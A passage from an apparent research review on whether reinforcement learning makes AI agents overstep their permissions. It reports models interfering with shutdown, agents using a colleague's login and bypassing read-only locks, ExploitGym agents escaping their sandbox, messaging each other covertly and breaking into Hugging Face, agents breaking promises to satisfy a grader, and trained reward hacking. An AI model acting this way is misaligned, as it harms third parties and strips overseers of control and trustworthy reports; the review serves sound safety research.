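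Palisade replied with further experiments that included clearer instructions. Its September 2025 paper reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes still interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. Wording had a strong effect in these experiments too. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is a problem for developers who rely on system prompts to set limits.

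The dispute was mostly about self-preservation, but a model can be overeager without it. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some mathematics problems has put the task ahead of an instruction, whatever its reason. When the prompt made the order of priority clear, the models Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested followed it. That doesn't explain why some models favoured finishing the task when the prompt left the order open. Palisade suggested that training might reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions, but its experiments didn't vary the training.

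### Whether a prompt effect rules out training

A clear prompt can suppress a tendency that training created. Suppose a model given a vague prompt oversteps in 5% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 60% afterwards, and a clear prompt lowers both rates to zero. A researcher who has only the final model will see the clear prompt eliminate the oversteps, and may blame the vague prompt. Another researcher who compares the two checkpoints under the vague prompt will find that training added 55 percentage points. Both measurements are right, because most of the oversteps needed both the vague prompt and the training.

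Every study in this section resembles the first researcher's. Developers had already trained these models with reinforcement learning before the tests, so this training could be necessary for overeager behavior without showing up in the comparisons, like the yellow corn in Rothman and Greenland's example. If the models' reinforcement learning differed in kind or amount, the effect of those differences would be part of the model's share in *SNARE*, but so would the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and ability.

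Some of the variation that looks like an effect of the scaffold could also come from training. A model trained inside one scaffold may learn to act boldly there and remain more cautious elsewhere. A test that moves the model between scaffolds would then detect a difference that reinforcement learning had produced. In the first benchmark by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the three shared models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. Such training could explain that pattern, but so could differences in the scaffolds' instructions.

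The agents in the locked-file tests stopped every time the user asked them to, so they could still respect the lock after training. This weakens the simple account in which reinforcement learning leaves an agent unable to stop. The remaining question was how the agents behaved when nobody mentioned the lock.

### What remains after a clear rule

Overstepping that continues after the prompt has forbidden it is better evidence of a disposition in the model. Lim and Neo looked for it by cutting 100 recordings of real coding sessions partway through and having another model play the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. Combining each session with three situations and three models produced 900 audits. The real openings seem to have kept the tests believable, since the agents said they suspected a test in only five audits.

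In one situation, the agent's login failed and a colleague's login was available. The agents used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. In another, the user only asked questions, but the agents edited files in 6% to 31% of audits, and Kimi K3 did so most often. The system prompt had told all the agents to make the smallest change that fulfilled the request. In the last, the task required changing a read-only file, and the agents tried to bypass the restriction in 87% to 94% of audits.

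Lim and Neo then repeated the read-only audits with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped committing breaches, with none in 100 audits each, but Kimi K3 still committed 13 in 100. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although with 100 audits, Kimi K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

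The method has several weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Flash both played the user and judged the results, including those of a model from its own family. Three exchanges are too few to show what happens late in a long session. In the situation with the colleague's login, some agents never came across the login, which partly explains the low rates. In the situation with only questions, a human checker agreed with only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged. The result for the project rule rests on a different judge, which matched the human in all eight cases the human could decide.

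For Kimi K3, the rule removed roughly 85% of the breaches, so the missing rule was a cause of most of them. The other 13 need a different explanation. The model probably didn't mistake the lock for a fault, because the rule put the file off limits. In one audit, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way round it, which seems like a deliberate choice to put the task ahead of the rule. In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule, left the file alone and made the change somewhere else. That looks more like a habit that the model corrected too late.

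GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro continued the same sessions under the same rule, so the difference probably comes from the models, and any stage of training could be the source. The remaining breaches are consistent with Moonshot's suspicion about training on long tasks. They are equally consistent with Moonshot having trained Kimi K3 less thoroughly to follow project rules, or with its pretraining text having contained more examples of programmers working around locks.

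The number of breaches that remain after a rule is added also doesn't measure how much training contributes to overeager behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to get past the lock about nine times in ten without the rule, but had no breaches once it was added. All three models had learned this default at some stage of training, and a sentence or two of instructions was enough to override it in two of them.

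## Evidence from inside training runs

Records of a training run can help show which stage of training gave a model a habit, because they contain the model's attempts at tasks throughout the run. Tests on the finished model can't show this. Developers seldom let outsiders see these records, so nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own models.

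### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed account followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. This is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many got onto the internet, exchanged messages through an internal server, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, and Sol did some.

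Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' attack on Hugging Face for the research organization METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, which makes the attack a case of reward hacking. It was also overeager, because the agents pursued their assigned task by breaking into a company without authorization.

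For its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the research model's written reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of attempts from past training and evaluation runs.

### What the training rewarded

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular date and hour as its "updated" time. The site's interface had no setting for the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The post met the specification, and the agent received a positive reward.

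The agent was authorized to change one timestamp, and it took over a computer to do so. Unlike the deletion in the cleanup example, this overstep earned the score, so training would have encouraged it if attempts that didn't take over the computer failed.

In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, got access to the original and copied it, which also earned a positive reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

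Similar behaviour appeared in office work. In May 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on a spreadsheet task that unintentionally proved impossible, because it required files from the internet and the agent had no access. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried unsuccessfully to break into an internal server to get a connection. Unlike AISI's scenarios, this task involved no hacking contest that could explain the attempt.

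OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of this kind increased during one training run that contributed to the research model. It was most common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make this difficult in very large runs. The incentive to overstep therefore arose by accident, unlike in Shen's experiment. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its tasks created this incentive.

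The size of the increase is also unclear, because OpenAI plots it over "some part of training" and gives neither a starting nor a final rate in the text. The category is broad enough to include probing that would not count as overeager, such as opening ordinary files. It consists mainly of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided.

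Overall cheating also rose in more than one run, but most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a model to look for shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize.

The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant during one contributing run, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

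OpenAI believes that this behaviour began with legitimate training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and some agents improvised their own channels when that tool was switched off. If this is right, rewarding an authorized action in training can lead a model to overstep later by repeating it where nobody has authorized it. Removing faulty tasks would not prevent that. But OpenAI has not reported a run without the collaboration training, so this remains its interpretation of the records.

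### Tasks without an honest solution

Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may just be very hard. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an exercise with no legitimate solution, which ExploitGym's designers had included by mistake. An agent that keeps working on such an exercise will eventually run out of permitted things to try.

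Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some received far more reasoning than customers can buy. Because OpenAI set the amounts, this comparison is better evidence than one between agents that happened to reason for different lengths of time. But it doesn't show whether longer reasoning raised the reaching rate or the crossing rate after many failures.

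These findings describe the situation in which the agents overstepped, and training can still be the underlying cause. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues this in response to OpenAI, which had called the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. It says that some impossible tasks will always slip through, and that developers deliberately make models persistent because persistence is useful. It names reinforcement learning as the root cause, saying that the models cheated, training reinforced the cheating, and the models then cheated more.

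That sequence fits the records, but in its shorter account OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the research model's conduct during the cyber tests.

The agents also persisted because of what they believed about the scoring. Most already had the correct flag, which they had derived from public code. They continued the attack because they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the further work could not have improved their results. It is easier to explain why agents kept going after they had the answer if they were concerned with satisfying the grader's criteria than if they merely had a habit of getting past obstacles.

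### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. With the system prompt and scaffold that customers use, the rate can be less than a hundredth of the rate with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT scaffold in one part of its technical report and to the Codex scaffold in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

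The effect is much larger than most effects in tests that vary the prompt or scaffold, but OpenAI changed both together, so their separate contributions are unknown. OpenAI also doesn't give the underlying rates. A hundredfold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which would mean very different things to a user. The word "can" suggests that some comparisons showed a smaller drop.

As with other prompt effects, a hundredfold drop doesn't mean that training explains only 1% of the behaviour. The condition in which the model misbehaved most may have resembled its training. OpenAI says that research workloads, including training, often run without the safeguards it uses for customers. If the model learned to overstep under short prompts with few restrictions, the habit should be strongest under those conditions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* accepts the result for a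 simpler reason, that hacking makes much less sense in a customer product.

### What a rise within one run rules out

All attempts in a reinforcement learning run trace back to the same starting checkpoint, so changes in pretraining data or earlier fine-tuning can't explain why the model probed its surroundings more often later in the run. Comparisons between released models can't rule out either explanation. Pretraining may still have introduced the behaviour at a low rate, which the run then increased.

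Growing ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. An agent needs some skill to discover that its browser has administrator rights, and a model is more likely to have that skill later in training. But ability explains successful break-ins better than attempts, since a weak agent can also go looking for hidden files.

A changing mix of tasks could produce a rise without any change in the model. Suppose an agent probes its surroundings in 40% of tasks with broken tools and 2% of the others. If 5% of tasks have broken tools early in a run, the overall rate is 3.9%. If unstable infrastructure or harder tasks raise that share to 20% later on, the overall rate more than doubles to 9.6%, even though the agent behaves the same way in each type of task.

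In May, agents in this run began leaving each other notes, some of which explained how to reach the internet. Researchers normally treat attempts in training as separate from one another, but here later agents could read what earlier ones had written. Part of the increase may therefore have come from information that had accumulated on a server rather than from updates to the model.

The reviewers also knew what to look for. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. This would raise the count throughout the run, and would exaggerate the slope if later attempts resembled the incident more closely than earlier ones. OpenAI also chose which run to plot and doesn't describe the trend in the other runs that contributed to the model.

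Even if these alternatives are correct, training rewarded overstepping in at least some tasks, and OpenAI says this reinforced the behaviour. The records don't show how much of the later increase this reinforcement explains.

### Measuring what a model does for its grader

Giving several checkpoints the same tasks removes the problem of a changing task mix. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. They used their test for reward-seeking, in which two copies of a model learn opposite claims about what the grader prefers.

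Most of their tests used choices with no correct answer. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented news articles, style guides and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers the one-line form and users prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code for the same problems.

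The documents always set the grader against someone else for a reason. If they described only the grader's taste, a model might infer that users shared it and adopt the one-line form to please them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as a difference between two rates:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when their preferences are reversed

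Here f is one of the two styles. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other party.

The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, which made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 in all. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

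On average, the gap in favour of the grader over every other authority grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the other main sets.

The promise task is more relevant to overeager actions than the choice between a loop and a one-line expression, which is harmless. The agent must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't complete the coding task without that tool. For this test, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

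| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers report the style results in log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. Converting the promise results to the same scale gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the gap grows on either scale. A second test, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed the same pattern.

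Using a tool after promising not to is close to an overeager action, with deception added. More training made this behaviour depend more on what the model had learned would score well, rather than simply making it more frequent. When the documents described a grader that valued honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint did under either set of documents. A fixed habit of ignoring restrictions would not have produced a drop from 87% to 9%.

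Without such documents, however, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed completion was what counted. A model with this disposition would overstep in ordinary work if its training had mostly rewarded finished tasks.

Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they checked accounted for the increase. Two of these were that later checkpoints may absorb the documents better, or may reason for longer and so have more chance to recall them. The documents also changed behaviour in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its usual level, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty.

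The researchers also tested the measure on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. When the models chose between loops and one-line expressions, the mean gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

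The o3 run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most reports of overeager agents are also about newer models.

### Anthropic's reviews of training

Anthropic looked for overeager behaviour in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 before the Hugging Face incident. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized them and then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Overeager behaviour was among the three most common concerns in the reinforcement learning transcripts. The model sometimes made more radical changes to code than the user had requested.

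The review confirms that the model behaved this way while it was learning, so the behaviour didn't begin with customers' prompts or permissions. The review doesn't show whether training strengthened or weakened the behaviour, because Anthropic gives no rate and doesn't compare early and late transcripts, although its sample covered much of training. Anthropic warns that the transcripts mostly show behaviour that was still changing and don't directly reflect the finished model. A habit can be common in such a sample because training is rewarding it or because training is still removing it.

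In later models, Anthropic examined activations, the internal signals a network produces as it works. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of these signals found signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of Claude Opus 4.8's sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Reviewing only the written reasoning would have missed these cases. OpenAI's review relied heavily on what agents wrote, so it could have missed similar ones.

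Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from other environments, and that this difference grew over training. When researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior. The fall in reward suggests that the model had been using its representation of the grader to score well, although changing a network's activations can also lower its performance in general. A model may also be aware of its grader and still respect every restriction, so these results support one way that reinforcement learning could lead to overeagerness but do not show that it did.

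### How OpenAI traced the goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced a harmless but unwanted habit almost all the way to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

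OpenAI then compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs on the same task matters because some tasks might lead to both creature words and high scores for unrelated reasons.

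The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures rose over training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Outputs from reinforcement learning were also included in the data for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, which could pass the habit to a new model before its own reinforcement learning began.

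OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the investigators found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. It did not report results from a model trained without the reward, which would be the final test of whether the reward caused the mentions.

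The goblin habit spread quickly beyond the prompt under which training had rewarded it. This is a reason to be cautious about the hundredfold drop, because a model that learned to overstep in bare research environments may also do so elsewhere.

The table sets the steps of this investigation beside what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about overeager actions.

| Step in the goblin investigation | Equivalent for overeager actions |
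|---|---|
| Find the conditions in which the habit is most common | Partly done. Probing was most common when tools were missing or broken, and the message board mostly discussed unsolved tasks. Neither finding identifies a particular reward. |
| Compare rewards with and without the habit on the same tasks | Not reported. OpenAI describes individual oversteps that earned a positive reward. |
| Track the habit over training | Done for out-of-bounds probing in one run, without rates in the text. |
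| Check whether it spreads beyond the rewarded condition | Partly done. Agents improvised ways to communicate when the official tool was off, but OpenAI inferred the link to earlier training. |
| Search recycled fine-tuning data for it | Not reported. |
| Remove the reward and train again | Not reported. OpenAI is expanding graders that reward a model for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. |

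The most important gap is the lack of a comparison between the rewards for oversteps and for restrained attempts at the same tasks. A few rewarded oversteps show that the incentive existed somewhere in training, but it would have been weak if restrained attempts usually scored just as well. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than oversteps, because a word search finds nearly all of them, while a monitor has to judge what the user had permitted before labeling an action an overstep.

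Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the findings about training. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents from training and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. METR has since called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

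## Experiments that train models under controlled conditions

Researchers can learn how a model would have behaved with different rewards by training several copies of it in different ways. The records of a single training run can't provide this information. Most of these researchers use small open models, and many measure reward hacking instead of overeager actions.

### Learning to cheat on code

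In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model and told it about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by fine-tuning it on invented documents or by describing the cheats in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where cheating could earn the reward. The hints seem to have been necessary. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that Anthropic struggled to get Claude to find the cheats without them.

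Once reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the documents alone had not raised the model's overall misbehaviour score.

Preventing the cheating, safety training on a wide range of situations, and changing the training prompt all worked as remedies. When the prompt explicitly allowed cheating, learning to cheat no longer led to the same wider misbehaviour. The rewarded actions are the same under either prompt, but the model breaks no rule by taking them if cheating is allowed. Overeager actions also differ from ordinary ones in whether the user permitted them, so a model may learn something different from a rewarded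 action if it believes the user allowed it.

Sabotage is not overeager behaviour, so the cheating is closer to the subject, especially where it changes something the user wanted left alone.

### Repeating the experiment outside Anthropic

Golechha and colleagues at AISI had no access to Claude or Anthropic's environments. They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems in which three cheats worked. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way with the cheats disabled.

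| How the models learned about the cheats | Which models learned to cheat | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt described the cheats and forbade them | All four, in most runs | Up on two tests for most models, but hardly at all for gpt-oss-120b |
| Invented documents described them | Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B, but neither gpt-oss model | Clearly up for Olmo 32B, uncertain for Olmo 7B |
| Both | All four | Up for three models, down for gpt-oss-120b |

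The cheating reproduced well, even in models whose prompt had forbidden it, but the wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the document setting, most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases, so a single training run gives an unreliable estimate of the size of the effect.

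Two of Anthropic's findings did not reproduce clearly. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, the documents raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, so rewarded cheating can't have caused all of it. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 7B under six prompts. It learned to cheat under all of them, and on two of the tests it misbehaved most when trained with prompts that permitted cheating, the reverse of what Anthropic's result would predict. They call this result unclear, and it comes from one run per prompt.

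Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 without hints on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, and both models discovered exploits by themselves. The trained models also cheated more in unfamiliar tests, but their scores for wider misbehaviour stayed near zero. One reader replied that several private attempts to produce wider misbehaviour through reinforcement learning had also failed and gone unpublished. If that is true, the published record makes wider misbehaviour after such training look more common than it is.

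In a further run, the researchers added a prompt telling the model never to cheat. The model obeyed briefly, and its reward fell. Then it started cheating again and its reward recovered. It never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts they read. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to disregard a clear prohibition if doing so increases its reward.

In unfamiliar environments, however, the trained models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, so they had not become generally relentless. A slight length penalty during training may explain this, but the result still counts against the idea that rewarding cheating is enough to make an agent persist through every obstacle.

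*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests whether a model that has first learned rules against cheating still learns to cheat when rewarded for it. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for cheating in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. An ordinary copy of the model went from cheating on 3% of one set of impossible tasks to cheating on 38%. The copies trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

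Those questions were single conversational exchanges, whereas the cheating took place over many steps with tools. AISI saw a similar result in Mythos 5, which gave the right answer when asked about an attack but carried it out during a task. The researchers note that rewarding the model for following the rules during agentic tasks might have worked better.

In a separate experiment, they rewarded harmful answers. Before giving a harmful answer, the copies with the constitution argued 92% of the time that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for ordinary gpt-oss-20b. Knowing a rule seems to have led the model to argue against applying it.

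### Changing the text a model learns from

The documents in the AISI replication resemble a small addition to pretraining. Models trained on them cheated very rarely on coding problems without any hint, and the original models never did. Reinforcement learning then made cheating common in the two Olmo models. This fits the theory that earlier text produces a low initial rate of cheating, which rewards then amplify. But the same procedure failed with both gpt-oss models, so training on text about a cheat is not always enough.

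In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

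| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. On the covered questions, the model trained on ordinary text then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, though the comparison is approximate because the later test added a system prompt asking for good behaviour. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text.

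Pretraining text can therefore give a model a leaning that later training doesn't remove. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as including them throughout. However, the later training included no reinforcement learning on tasks, which might have eroded the difference. The models were also too weak to work as agents, and the questions covered matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown. An equivalent experiment on overeager behaviour would have to vary text about programmers who tidy up unasked or work around a lock, then observe what the agent does to real files.

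### Training with a cost for overstepping

Shen's experiment is closer to overeager behaviour than any of these, because the agent exceeded a stated limit to do more of the user's task. Rewarding the task alone made violations much more common, and adding a penalty made them rare.

A model could also avoid violations by learning to do little, whatever the user permits. Shen tested for this by widening the agent's permission. The penalised model then used the extra resources and completed more authorized work than the starting model, so it had learned to adjust to what it was allowed to do.

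Li and Shi's penalty for destructive commands also reduced violations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* placed a model in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests that graded it, and compared penalties for detected cheating with prompts that permitted cheating. The best of these methods produced models that performed about as well as models trained where cheating was impossible. All three studies used models with about four billion parameters, so they show that such penalties can reduce misbehavior, but not how large the effect would be in a frontier agent.

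A penalty can also fail completely. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, studied agents that run more checks than the task needs, such as repeating a test that has already passed. These extra checks seldom change the project's files, so most would not count as overeager, but they are another way of doing more than the user asked. When the request didn't specify how much to check, runs with extra checks succeeded about as often as runs without them (98.0% and 97.1%), so a reward for success neither encouraged nor discouraged the habit.

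Luo and colleagues then trained a 4B model, rewarding only attempts that succeeded without unnecessary checks. After 12 rounds, the rate of excess checking had gone from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Training probably failed to reduce the rate because in 71% of the groups of attempts, every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups.

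They give a formula for this. If an attempt has probability ρ of earning the reward, a group of G attempts contains a difference with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G

Suppose an agent shows restraint 70% of the time at each decision, always succeeds, and makes eight attempts per task. With two decisions in a task, ρ is 0.49 and 99% of groups contain both restrained and overstepping attempts. With eight decisions, ρ is about 0.06 and the share of such groups is 38%. With 20 decisions, the share is 0.6%. A penalty on whole attempts may therefore work on short tasks but provide almost no training signal on long ones, where overstepping is most worrying. Shen's penalty had more of these differences to act on, since the starting model already kept within the limit in 72.9% of attempts.

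Training that compared a restrained action with an excessive one at the same moment in a run lowered the rate of excess from 70.3% to 58.9%. Comparisons at random moments lowered it only to 67.7%.

Luo and colleagues couldn't train frontier models, but they ran four of them on the same tasks. The models checked too much in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs when the request left the amount of checking open, and in 2.6% to 21.4% when it stated the amount. Current agents therefore do check too much, but how often depends heavily on the wording of the request.

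### Training with someone to ask

In theory, an agent that trains without a user has no reason to stop and ask. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* extends this idea to training that includes some tasks where the right response is to report a problem, such as a missing file. An agent discovers most such problems quickly, so if no long task rewards giving up, it may learn to report being stuck early in a task but to keep going no matter what later on. The essay offers no experiment, and its author admits having no direct evidence about how developers simulate users.

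Agents that can question a simulated user during training don't necessarily learn to ask good questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it gave the next piece of information in response to any vague question. The agent learned to ask the same vague question repeatedly, so the researchers had to use a stricter simulated user for training.

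*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gave an agent a bonus for repairing misunderstandings, for example by asking the user to repeat something, but success on new tasks did not change. The bonus made the training signal differ from the ordinary task reward in only 2% to 7% of groups. The agent already asked often, but it could not identify which requirement was still open. *SpeakRL* (2025) instead rewards agents for both the timing and the content of their questions, because its researchers doubt that a reward for the outcome alone would reliably teach this.

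These studies are mainly about getting the information needed to complete a task. An agent that asks for a missing booking date might still use a colleague's login without asking, so getting better at requesting missing information is only weak evidence of restraint.

### Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one agent

Several teams have compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning, and the agents' working habits changed in different ways. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), tool calls per run rose from 31.3 to 40.9 and tool errors from 5.9 to 8.8. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), runs became slightly shorter, and the share of tool calls made to the general command shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9% as the agent switched to more specialized tools. Such changes could raise or lower the reaching rate.

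Fine-tuning can also produce persistence without reinforcement learning. In *Agent-R²* (2026), fine-tuning taught a 4B model to inspect more files and keep trying after errors, and reinforcement learning mostly preserved this behavior while reducing the errors. If the final model had been compared only with the base model, the habit would have looked like an effect of reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to three differently fine-tuned versions of a model, and the versions afterwards used tools quite differently. None of these four comparisons included a count of overeager actions.

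*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) directly measures how often models exploit flaws. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on fine-tuning, did so in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Different pretraining can't explain that gap. But the models' later training differed in more than its use of reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's stronger reasoning may have helped it find the flaws, so the researchers don't treat the result as isolating the effect of reinforcement learning.

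Fine-tuning can also teach models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When nobody asked them to look for exploits, the gpt-oss models still used them in about 25% of cases and the Qwen models in under 5%. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers collected solutions from a model that had permission to cheat on faulty tests, then removed every solution that cheated. A model fine-tuned on the remaining solutions, without the permission, still cheated far more than before. Something in those solutions, perhaps the reasoning, had passed on the tendency. If the same applies to overstepping, a developer who filters out every successful overstep may not remove the tendency to overstep.

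### From artificial training to real agents

A sceptic can object that these experiments show only what can happen. Shen selected tasks in which breaking the limit always earned the highest reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, every coding environment in the cheating experiment was exploitable, and the researchers call their conditions deliberately artificial. MacDiarmid and colleagues used real production environments, but they first told the model how to cheat. A company that repairs faulty tasks and penalizes violations might see none of these effects.

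The usual reply is that an effect shown to be possible in an experiment becomes more convincing when the same signs appear in real training. In training where nobody had planted incentives to overstep, OpenAI found individual oversteps that had been rewarded, as well as a rise in out-of-bounds probing during one run.

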